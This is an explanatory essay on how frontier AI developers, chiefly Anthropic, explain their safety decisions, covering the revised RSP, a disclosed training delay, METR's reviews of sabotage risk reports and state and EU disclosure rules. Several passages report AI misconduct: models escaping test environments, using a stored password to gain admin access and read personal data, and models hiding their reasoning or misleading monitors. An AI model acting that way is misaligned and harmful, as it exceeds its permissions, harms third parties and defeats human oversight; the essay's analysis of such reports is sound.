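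Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the RSP irrevocably committed Anthropic, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what, and who made important plans because of those promises. The main example he had come across was a quotation from Hubinger, who says that critics misused the quotation. Hubinger had been answering people who claimed that the RSP didn't specify when Anthropic would pause. He argued that it did, and that whether the company might later rewrite the policy was a separate question.

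His critics found this distinction unhelpful. One wrote that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment whenever it likes, and that Anthropic should have called the RSP an internal document, published for transparency, which promised nothing about the future. This goes a bit too far, because a promise that a company can revise still has some force if revising it requires a board vote and brings public criticism. But it has much less force than a promise the company can't revise, and those who heard about the mast had reason to think Anthropic couldn't revise this one.

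Karnofsky treated weak political support for a slowdown as something Anthropic had to work around, but a commenter objected that the company had helped to weaken that support, because Amodei had publicly dismissed the idea of a pause. The commenter said that if competition was forcing Anthropic to give up safety measures, the company should be telling the public so as loudly as possible. An employee answered that the new policy helped by informing the public about risks and setting out what the whole industry would need to do. Amodei later met part of the commenter's demand in his September essay, which argued that developers must slow down, though he still rejects a full pause.

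Someone else was astonished that people had discussed the change at such length without mentioning money. Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic listed its shares, and Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* makes a similar point about the company, which raised $30 billion in the month it dropped the pause commitment. The conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't determine whether Karnofsky's arguments are right. The timing is weak evidence of a financial motive, because Anthropic raises money so often that most of its policy changes will fall near a funding round.

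### Whether a later explanation repairs the damage

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguished several duties we have to people we have led to expect something. One is to take reasonable steps to keep them from losing out because of that expectation, for instance by warning them in time. Another is that if we gave them a firm assurance because they wanted one, we must normally do what we said unless they release us.

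Karnofsky's explanation came too late to serve as a warning. A researcher who had turned down another job in 2024 because of the RSP could use it to decide whether to stay, but couldn't get the other job back. A legislator who had thought a law less urgent because companies were binding themselves had already lost two years in which to work on it.

Some of the reliance on these commitments is hard to trace to individuals, which may be why Karnofsky saw so few examples. One critic estimated that around 60% of the AI safety community's talent and funding had gone into a plan in which evaluators test models and companies commit to act on the results, rather than into campaigning for laws that would slow AI directly. Another commenter thought that estimate was too high. A METR employee said that only two or three of METR's current staff had been doing full-time technical safety work before they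 joined, which critics also disputed. Even if the true share is much lower, many people seem to have planned on the assumption that such commitments would last.

The explanation still helps people who accept it decide how far to rely on Anthropic's next policy. Someone in the thread who had defended RSPs admitted that a critic's view of the policies had held up better than their own. But only earlier notice would have protected those who had relied on the promise. Anthropic presumably worked on version 3.0 for months, and could have announced at the start that the pause commitment was in doubt. It could also have kept the old rule for any model already in training.

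### The delay in the prospectus and in the essay

Anthropic's next major safety decision was a delay that it described to two audiences, five weeks apart. The company first disclosed it on 26 October 2026, in the prospectus for its share listing. Amodei then presented it as an example of voluntary restraint in his second essay on pacing the frontier, published on 30 November. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* describes the prospectus disclosure, and StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the relevant paragraph of the essay.

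| | Prospectus, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More than a month | At least six weeks, "from November to January" |
| Reason | Better protection against theft of model weights and intellectual property | Better security for model weights and better alignment |
| How Anthropic presents it | A risk to investors, since pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors | A proactive step to hold itself to a higher safety standard |

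*Model weights* are the numbers that encode what a model has learned, so anyone who steals them can run the model.

The two accounts of the delay's length are compatible. The essay's "from November to January" could mean anything from 32 days to 13 weeks, and the minimum of six weeks is the only precise figure. Anthropic filed the prospectus before November, so it was disclosing a decision to start a training run late. The headlines about a halt or a pause wrongly suggest that it interrupted one.

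The reasons given for the delay differ more. NDTV and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) both report that the prospectus attributed the delay to the risk of theft, and neither mentions alignment. A company with no interest in safety might also postpone a training run that costs many millions of dollars if it thought someone would steal the result. Delaying a model because its alignment isn't good enough is much stronger evidence of how a developer treats danger to outsiders.

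The difference may have an innocent explanation. The lawyers may have mentioned only the reason that mattered for that risk factor, or alignment may have become a larger part of the work during November. Amodei may have preferred the reason that better suited an essay about safety. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is true, so they should be cautious about treating alignment as the actual reason.

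Amodei also wrote that the delay was not due to any safety or security incident, or a credible concern that one had occurred. But the prospectus disclosed that four models had escaped their test environments and accessed real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. In one case, an early version of a model found a stored password, gained administrator access to another organisation's system and read someone's personal data. Anthropic said a mistake in tests with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. It responded by suspending some cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement learning environments.

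Those pauses were separate from the pretraining delay, so Amodei's denial may be accurate. But a company might well raise its standards after such failures without seeing any one of them as the cause. He could have made the denial more informative by saying what convinced the company that its old standard was too low.

### How the two audiences heard about the company's plans

The prospectus and the essay also describe Anthropic's wider plans differently. After reading the full filing, thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company played down the dangers of AI and its willingness to pay for safety. By his account, Anthropic told investors that its core plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if that plan failed. In the essay, Amodei asks for laws that would stop this process from becoming fully automatic.

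A company can consistently want a speed limit for the whole industry and still intend to move as fast as its competitors until there is one. But an investor who read only the prospectus might not expect the company to campaign for limits on its core plan, and a citizen who read only the essay might not realise how much the company's business depended on that plan. Anthropic could have included both facts in both documents.

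Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog that is very critical of Anthropic, says the company gave legislators a third version. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In the November essay, Amodei says states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

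Tech Trenches treats the leaked draft as the better guide to what Anthropic wants. That is reasonable for Anthropic's position in October, but within days of the reports an Anthropic policy employee said the company would update the language on state laws. The essay may reflect a real change of position. If so, the change came after the public saw the draft.

### What outsiders can check about the delay

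Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay happened. The company never published the original November date, outsiders won't see the day training begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. It also kept launching products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did move something. Only the essay cites alignment as a reason, and it carries less legal weight. The essay's timing shows that the quiet period after the listing did not stop Anthropic from discussing the decision, perhaps because the prospectus had already disclosed the main fact.

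It is harder to know how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time and computing power for the next stage of their training. In that case, the delay might barely slow it down. Another commenter thought that an employee would expose a fake pause, which is plausible if Anthropic did no extra safety work. But staff might not see anything to report if the company just called a convenient gap in its schedule a pause.

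Anthropic could resolve much of this without helping anyone steal its models. It could publish the original start date once training has begun, say how it used the computing power in the meantime, and have an outside reviewer confirm that it met the new standard before starting. METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, so its staff may have been there when Anthropic made the decision.

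The same difficulty affects a new rule Amodei announced in the essay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety work, and that the essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14-day wait or publishing a record of it. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, but outsiders can't learn much from it without published results.

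### What staff told Axios

Less than a week before the essay, Mills published her Axios report on what employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their unreleased models. According to IBTimes UK's summary, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, sources said that some models had hidden how they reached their answers, or had given misleading explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. In some tests, the models had been difficult or even impossible to control. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to trick them.

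This account is hearsay, because IBTimes UK is reporting what Mills heard from unnamed employees. IBTimes UK doesn't specify which company's models behaved in which way. But some of the account fits what the companies had already admitted, including OpenAI's finding that its newer models were better at evading monitoring.

In their answers, OpenAI discussed new safety requirements and Anthropic discussed its willingness to slow down. Neither company said there whether the staff had described the tests accurately, or what executives had told employees who wanted to stop training new models. Representative Greg Casar responded that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly.

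Six days later, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic wanted better alignment before its next training run. This reason matched the staff's worries more closely than the prospectus had. In his paragraph on the delay, he doesn't mention any disagreement inside the company. The employees who had argued for stopping may know whether the six-week delay was a concession to them, a compromise between several camps, or a decision executives had already made for other reasons.

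## What the AI safety community asks developers to explain

Staff can question executives directly, but most people who worry about AI have to ask in public and hope that a company replies. Over the years some have made general requests, asking developers to answer questions about strategy, to publish safety arguments and new capabilities, to be as frank about danger in public as in private, or to open nearly all their research. People call all of this transparency, but a company could fully satisfy one request and ignore the rest.

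### Answers to strategic questions

In 2022 OpenAI published a plan for aligning advanced AI, which was roughly to get help from AI systems that are not yet fully aligned. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, thought the plan was bad but praised OpenAI for stating it. In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, their colleague Rob Bensinger passed on their request that Anthropic and DeepMind publish their plans too. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) A company could include alternatives that depended on what it later learned, and could leave sensitive details vague.

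The MIRI researchers argued that a written plan puts a company's crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot contradictions and see what to revise when new evidence arrives. The response to OpenAI's plan supports this. One reader spent about two hours on the plan and listed assumptions it seemed to need, such as that dangerous failures would give clear warnings first. The reader wanted OpenAI to state these assumptions, publish predictions that would test them, and set up a way to change course if the predictions failed. Someone else asked for MIRI's own plan and learned that MIRI didn't have one. Bensinger thought a plan mattered most for organisations trying to build AGI, which MIRI was not.

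In February 2023 a commenter on *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an outsider's account based partly on conversations with staff, listed eight things they wanted Anthropic to answer:

- Which dangers worry it most and least?
- What does it think of the arguments that AGI will probably end in ruin?
- Would it stop competing and help another careful project that was close to building AGI?
- What evidence would change its reliance on experiments and gradual improvement?
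- What made its leaders doubt OpenAI's commitment to safety?
- What does it think of DeepMind's commitment?
- How does it expect to influence governance?
- What would it do with AGI if it built it?

OpenAI had already answered the third question for itself. In its 2018 Charter, it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as an example of when this would apply. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was vaguer in 2023. *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond* quotes his statement that if the balance between the benefits and harms of releasing models shifted, "we would significantly change our plans", but he doesn't say in that passage how anyone would recognise the shift.

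Another commenter in the February discussion proposed a useful test, which is whether a stated strategy rules out a large share of what a company might do or requires some very specific actions. Altman's sentence fails this test, while the Charter's promise passes because outsiders could catch OpenAI breaking it.

Anthropic published its *Core views* a month after the list appeared. The company described the dangers that worried it and defended its reliance on experiments, but did not say whether it would help a rival or what it would do with AGI. It had a fair reason to skip the questions about OpenAI and DeepMind, since judging a competitor's sincerity would start a quarrel and prove little.

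A LessWrong commenter later asked Anthropic how likely it was to keep total risk very low, at 0.25% for example, if AI overtook the best human experts within four years. The commenter also asked how likely Anthropic was to drop its RSP commitments to stay competitive. The commenter asked leaders to share their answers with everybody or, as a smaller step, with their own staff. If Anthropic had publicly answered the question about the RSP, people who relied on its pause commitment would have had some warning before version 3.0.

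Asking for answers requires less proof than accusing a company of being wrong. A comment in the *Call to demand answers from Anthropic* describes the claim that people must build AGI quickly to make it safe as extraordinary, and "can we ask them to explain it" as an ordinary request.

Without answers, outsiders have to guess at a company's cruxes. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* attributes five beliefs to Anthropic, including that very advanced AI is probably not that hard to align and that totalitarian regimes are fairly likely to misuse it. Such guesses can be wrong. In one LessWrong exchange, a critic of Anthropic argued that even a 15% chance that alignment required a pause of ten to thirty years made racing look crazy. Another user put the chance at about 5%, but said that raising it to 50% wouldn't really change their strategy, because they cared more about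 cutting the risk of disaster from 40% to 20%. The critic's claim wasn't a crux for that user. A company could prevent many such arguments by naming its cruxes.

### Safety arguments, new capabilities and whistleblowers

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The next month, they published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) in TIME, listing measures they both supported. They wrote that democratic debate about AI is impossible if the public, and even many experts, don't know what companies are building.

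Under their first measure, a developer would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as defined in its own safety plan. It would not have to explain how it produced the capability, and a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Developers would also publish the goals and principles they train a model to follow, as OpenAI and Anthropic had already begun to do. They would publish their safety cases, redacted where necessary, for scientists and the public to comment on, but no regulator would have to approve the safety cases. Employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks would have legal protection like that in SB 1047.

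It is fairly easy to check whether a company has met most of these requests. The one about capabilities is weaker, because a developer that defines few dangerous capabilities in its safety plan will have little to announce, and it can rewrite the plan. Anonymity would make the measure more acceptable to companies, but outsiders would not know which company to ask about its next steps. Anthropic went further in one respect by disclosing its unreleased model under its own name.

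Ball and Kokotajlo's safety cases would include reasons as well as facts. But like other safety cases, they would leave out the options a company rejected and the downsides it accepted.

Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* found similar demands among other experts. They wanted test results, forecasts and survey data, more detail on the risks companies expected and how they were preparing, and protection for whistleblowers. The article gives two examples of what prompted these demands. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about its safety tests, and OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted companies to disclose capabilities sooner after noticing them, to give society more time to prepare.

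### Candour about danger

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and Gabriel Alfour made a more personal demand in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They describe people who would like AGI research to stop but think this is politically impossible, and who publicly support something milder while taking care never to state a falsehood. Leahy and Alfour call this lying, whatever the motive, because it predictably gives others a false belief.

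They proposed a model statement for people who agree with it: in a sane world all progress towards AGI would stop, and if it doesn't, there is more than a 10% chance that everyone will die. They wanted two influential organisations to issue it first, and safety staff and company leaders to follow. They say many leaders of AI companies privately admit that progress should stop but don't say so publicly for competitive reasons. They don't name any of these leaders, so readers can't check the claim.

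Some of the people they criticised may not have believed the statement. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whose silence the post singled out, replied that he had often said the risk would be lower if the world built AI later and more slowly, usually adding that this would be costly and politically difficult. Another commenter thought that well-designed scaling policies, required by a regulator, could reduce the risk to below 5%. Someone with that view can support such policies without hiding anything. A colleague of Christiano's objected to the accusation itself, arguing that you can no longer reason with people once they treat your words as a calculated move.

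Commenters also judged the critics by their own standard. A campaign called Control AI had been attacking scaling policies anonymously, and its website later named a director who also worked at Conjecture. Even so, a speaker in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* agreed with Leahy and Alfour that when people hold back their full beliefs, they make honesty harder for everyone else. She disliked the words "lying" and "cowardice", and since moving to Washington she had grown more sympathetic to people who work with government.

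The request makes sense without the insult. A person meets it if their public opinion would not surprise friends who know their private one. A commenter on *Safety researchers should take a public stance* comes close. The commenter thinks, with about 70% confidence, that a global moratorium of a few decades would be better than the present course, but is much more pessimistic about one that leaves out hardware and algorithms. The commenter also says they weren't campaigning for a moratorium in 2025 because they thought it needed more public support first. So a person can be candid about the policy they consider ideal and still work for a lesser one.

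Many people who speak for companies don't meet this standard and don't expect others to. Another LessWrong user, who had recently appeared on a podcast, wrote that audiences should always assume a person representing a large company isn't fully speaking their mind. The user admitted that some listeners would draw false conclusions, but thought the tradeoff was worth it. Insiders may know how to discount such interviews, but a legislator who hears a calm safety researcher may conclude that there is little to worry about.

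Soares made a friendlier version of the argument in MIRI's 2025 *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He describes a dinner where the other guests cautiously suggested to an elected official that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official said he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also reports that he asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse his blunt new book with Yudkowsky. Five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement.

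The book's endorsements show that some serious people will listen to blunt warnings, but endorsing a book is easier than voting for a law. None of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. A friend of Soares's who had helped write SB 1047 was surprised by the endorsements but still wasn't sure a blunter bill would have done better.

A company is harder to hold to this standard than a person, because its staff disagree. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau ask employees who think the race is unacceptably dangerous, and would prefer a ban on AGI, to say so publicly. That is a lot to ask of someone whose employer could retaliate. The company could instead survey its staff anonymously about the risk and publish the distribution of answers. If Anthropic and OpenAI had done this in 2026, the public would have known how many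 employees shared the fears that Mills reported.

### Opening nearly all research

In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo runs, asked for far more than he and Ball had in 2024. Its transparency plan belongs to a larger scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Each government must be able to check how the other side uses its computing power without having to trust it. Model weights must be safe from foreign spies, and consumers must keep their access to the best models. The project considers four ways to arrange this:

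| Proposal | What leaves the research data centres | Can outsiders check safety arguments? | Share of algorithmic advances that would leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and documents | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, and researchers going home | Depends on the redactions | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, since staff must stay on site | No | About 14% |
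| Shutdown | Nothing, because large-scale research is banned | No new arguments to check | No estimate |

Under the first three, the weights of finished models also go to separate data centres that serve customers. The project calls its percentages very rough and invites security experts to improve them.

It prefers total research transparency. Each research data centre would keep model weights and some training data in a database that no human could read. A second database would hold almost everything else, including code and the models' chains of thought. Anyone could request material from this second database, and any material that left the data centre would go into a public archive. The public could also buy computing time at the data centre and run experiments on unfinished models.

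To make it harder to smuggle out the weights, the project would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second, and people would bid for the bandwidth. This limit wouldn't be enough by itself, because someone could copy out a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, in less than twelve days. The plan therefore relies mostly on keeping weights out of the readable database and on the public record of everything that leaves.

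The project's main argument is that if the research is secret, governments will have to rely on the companies they are trying to regulate for advice. Officials negotiating a slowdown would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and which new algorithms to allow, and the only experts with up-to-date knowledge would work for those companies. Showing the research to rival companies and selected academics would help, but rivals share an interest in avoiding rules for the whole industry, and the government might choose the wrong academics.

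Openness would also change what companies want to work on. Many researchers think being able to read a model's chain of thought helps safety, but each company has a reason to explore designs that would lose this benefit, in case a competitor gets there first. If everyone could see such work immediately, it would bring no lasting advantage, and companies could stop worrying that others were doing it secretly.

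The drawback is that secret projects would get most of the new algorithms. The project accepts this because it fears bad regulation more than covert development and doubts that anyone could keep algorithms secret from determined spies. Someone who thinks a hidden project is the greater danger should prefer one of the stricter arrangements. The project also concedes that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them if they couldn't hide the results.

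A single developer can't reasonably adopt this plan today, because doing so would give its methods to competitors who published nothing in return and had not agreed to slow down. Even total research transparency would not reveal every reason that influenced a decision. The public could read the code and the test results, but executives could still discuss a release in private.

### Facts or reasons, and for whom

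The people making these requests disagree about whether facts or reasons matter more. Greenblatt would give priority to evidence, while the strategic questions are almost entirely about reasons. A case described by Transformer suggests that facts alone are often not enough. OpenAI published the results of its biological tests for o1-preview, an early version of o1. An independent analyst praised the disclosure but could not tell from the results whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. The analyst needed the argument connecting the scores to that definition.

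They also disagree about the audience. Most of the demands in Transformer's article are meant to help outside experts check companies' claims, and a company that discovers a new route to a biological weapon should tell biosecurity specialists before it tells everyone. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* complains that researchers, executives and policymakers have long discussed AI safety behind closed doors. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, argues that most people, including most policymakers, have never heard of the risk of extinction from AI, and that policy organisations worry too much about seeming respectable. Developers should explain disputed test results to experts, but their reasoning about how much danger the public should accept should reach everyone, because that is not a technical question.

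The last disagreement is whether to rely on law or custom. Ball and Kokotajlo said that either could work for their measures, but whistleblower protection is worth much more when the employer can't withdraw it. California's SB 53 has since protected some AI employees who report catastrophic risks. The AI Futures plan needs a treaty. Candour about danger has to remain mostly a custom, because a law can punish false statements but can hardly order executives to reveal their private fears. Strategic questions are in between. A law could require a company to publish what would make it stop a training run, but a law requiring an honest view of a competitor would be much harder to write.

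### Naming a standard before criticising a company

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, objected on LessWrong to the way people criticise Anthropic. One post had claimed that Anthropic was now basically as focused on selling products as OpenAI. Ngo pointed out that both companies sell products but might differ greatly in how much staff, computing power or executive time they devote to them. He couldn't tell whether the critic knew how the companies compared on these measures. He wanted critics to make fewer claims and prove them, so that everyone could agree that a company had violated a particular, clear and desirable standard. Otherwise, he thought, they mostly created "a miasma of distrust".

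He acknowledged that his standard makes criticism harder. It is harder still because the company usually holds the evidence. Nobody outside Anthropic, for example, can count the hours its executives spend on sales. If critics may speak only when they can prove their case, the most secretive company will get the least criticism.

Disclosure itself is an exception, since outsiders can see when a company has published nothing. Suppose a standard required developers to publish their main reasons within a month of releasing, delaying or cancelling a major model. Anyone could apply it to every developer without inside information, and so meet Ngo's demand.

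Comparing companies in this way would also reduce the penalty for openness. In the argument over Anthropic's RSP, one LessWrong commenter worried that the company might respond to complaints about misleading statements by making fewer statements. Critics can avoid encouraging this by asking every developer the same question and judging silence more harshly than a flawed answer. The person who posed the eight questions did something like this in 2023, praising OpenAI and DeepMind for engaging and saying that Anthropic had engaged the least.

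### Whether transparency achieves anything without enforcement

Soares thinks modest requests can backfire. By his account, SB 1047 more or less amounted to asking companies to file annual safety reports. He had urged its drafters to say much more clearly that AI could cause human extinction and that the law needed real enforcement power. Politicians instead treated the bill as ordinary regulation of a promising industry. This made sense to him, because people who really expected everyone to die wouldn't ask for annual reports, and listeners can notice the mismatch. A friend of his who helped write the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker version might have become law, and the veto alone doesn't show which of them was right.

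Transformer's article argues that without binding rules, transparency is the only workable check on companies. It quotes Ajeya Cotra's fear that companies would break their safety policies, at least in spirit, if AI became very dangerous within a few years. Anthropic's pause commitment is a discouraging example, because the public could read both the commitment and the new version that removed it but had no power to stop the change.

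Publicity sometimes works faster. An Anthropic employee promised changes to the company's draft bill within days of the first news reports. This may be because Congress still had to act on the bill, so public anger could stop it, whereas Anthropic could change its own policy without anyone's permission. If so, published reasons are most useful when someone outside the company still has a decision to make.

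### What the scorecards reward

Several groups grade developers on safety, and companies that care about their reputation may respond to the grades. The best known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In its 2025 editions, a panel of outside experts used more than thirty indicators to grade companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for existential safety.

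Some indicators match the requests in this section quite closely. The panel considered whether a company had published a strategy for controlling very advanced AI, whether it disclosed the behaviour it trained its models to follow, how it treated whistleblowers, and what its leaders said in public about extreme risks. So a developer could earn credit for answering some strategic questions and for being candid. But no indicator specifically covered its reasons for releasing, delaying or cancelling a particular model, or for dropping a commitment. The Foundation Model Transparency Index also has no indicator specifically about these reasons.

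A scorecard could fill the gap by listing each developer's major decisions from the past year and awarding one point for each part of a good rationale: alternatives, cruxes, confidence, downsides and what would reverse the decision. Graders could score a rationale without agreeing with the decision or knowing whether the stated reasons were the real ones. They would also need to decide whether an employee's personal post, such as Karnofsky's defence of the new RSP, counts as the company's explanation. If such posts didn't count, Anthropic would have a reason to adopt the next one officially.

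## Confidential disclosure, redaction and outside reviewers

A developer that scored badly on such a list might reply that it had explained its decisions in full, but only to people it trusted with its secrets. Under the usual compromise, a few outsiders read the whole argument, and everyone else gets a redacted version along with the outsiders' verdict. Rivals learn little, and someone competent still checks for mistakes. How far the public can rely on the verdict depends on who makes the redactions and what the outsiders may say about them.

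### Anthropic's sabotage report of 2025

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on *sabotage risk*, the risk that a misaligned model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning its successors' training data. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. On 20 August it gave METR the full draft and a redacted version without the passages it wanted to keep from the public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the next two months.

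Anthropic said it made the redactions to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, and it asked METR to comment publicly on them. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, and whether the result fairly balanced the company's interests against society's interest in openness. It also considered whether any missing passage mattered to its own disagreements with the report.

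The redactions were small and covered technical details such as how Anthropic filtered its training data. Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. METR found them justified on balance, but asked the company to summarise its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. The published report then mentioned that METR had seen an estimate of how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4. It didn't give the estimate, so readers had to rely on METR, which couldn't verify the figure directly and had to rely on Anthropic.

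METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic read METR's text before publication. Both sides understood informally that Anthropic was checking for confidential information, not approving the conclusions, and METR says Anthropic changed nothing.

METR's questions probably achieved more than its check of the redactions. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including some about whether training had put pressure on the model's chain of thought to look harmless. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised its report. METR would not have discovered this by comparing the full draft with the redacted one. It also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but managed only one interview before it published.

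METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic was too confident that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning. Anthropic replied that it largely agreed with the reviews but didn't endorse every concern, and it published its report without waiting to settle the remaining disagreements.

### What California, New York and the EU require

Anthropic did all this voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets danger thresholds and reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can meet these requirements by describing its tests and procedures,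 without saying why it released the model.

The law does require a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A rule like this could have made Anthropic officially justify dropping its pause commitment. But Anthropic keeps its compliance framework separate from its RSP, so the duty probably doesn't cover changes to the RSP.

Under SB 53, a developer may redact only what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe and justify its redactions in the published version, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted text for five years. This is close to second-order publicity, since the rule for keeping secrets is itself public. However, nobody is responsible for routinely comparing the full document with the public one.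 California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but would first need some reason to suspect an improper redaction.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have let the state's attorney general read a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. The state has since rewritten the Act to follow California's law closely, so it too mostly requires developers to disclose facts. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days.

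The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, requires much more reasoning. A company that signs the safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers to the public. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, state the conditions that would invalidate that justification, and describe how the company decided to proceed. These requirements cover much of the five-point test, though they don't explicitly include the rejected alternatives or the downsides.

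The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The company may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards, and it doesn't have to justify what it omits. The summary must describe the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment in general terms, but needn't include the reasons for proceeding. Europeans may therefore never see the argument that officials accepted on their behalf, although those officials work for an institution that can ask a company to withdraw a model and fine it for refusing.

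The rules are vaguer about models that companies keep for their own use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, and that the EU code requires a description of how a company uses a model in its own development work. Neither specifies what information about internal use a developer must disclose. The paper proposes a list, including how long the models work without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Nearly all the items are factual, but one, what the company plans to do if it observes worrying behaviour, comes close to a statement of what would reverse a decision.

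Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a law that would apply only to the largest AI companies. The cutoff might be about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. These companies would have to publish a safety framework, certify that they were following it, and publish a system card with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic argued that a law would stop companies from withdrawing these disclosures as models became more powerful.

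Anthropic's published outline would allow redactions in system cards only to protect public safety or the security of the model. This is narrower than SB 53's list, which includes trade secrets. For frameworks, the outline would allow "reasonable redaction protections for sensitive information", which could cover almost anything. It does not require a company to justify a redaction or show the full text to an outsider. Under the outline, companies would publish more facts about testing but hardly any reasons for their decisions.

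### Redactions, omissions and approval clauses

METR's next check of Anthropic's redactions, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), was more detailed. The review covers a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, which had five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property, but METR pointed out that one of these contained only other commercially sensitive information. Anthropic had labelled the fifth as a matter of public safety, and METR thought the label should also mention operational security. METR accepted all five redactions, but thought some of the information in one could be made public with little harm to the company. These corrections are minor, but readers of the public version couldn't have made them.

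A report can also omit information without redacting it. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions in private, and some of the answers led METR to soften or drop a criticism. METR did not assess whether those answers belonged in the report, but it included some of them in its own review. It reported, for example, that an automated scan for rewards for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of Anthropic's training environments, and that staff had then given those environments a basic check by hand.

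Anthropic's general Risk Report of February 2026 shows why the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. In one section, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic had not asked for comment on any redactions in that section, but the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and a survey of how staff used the model.

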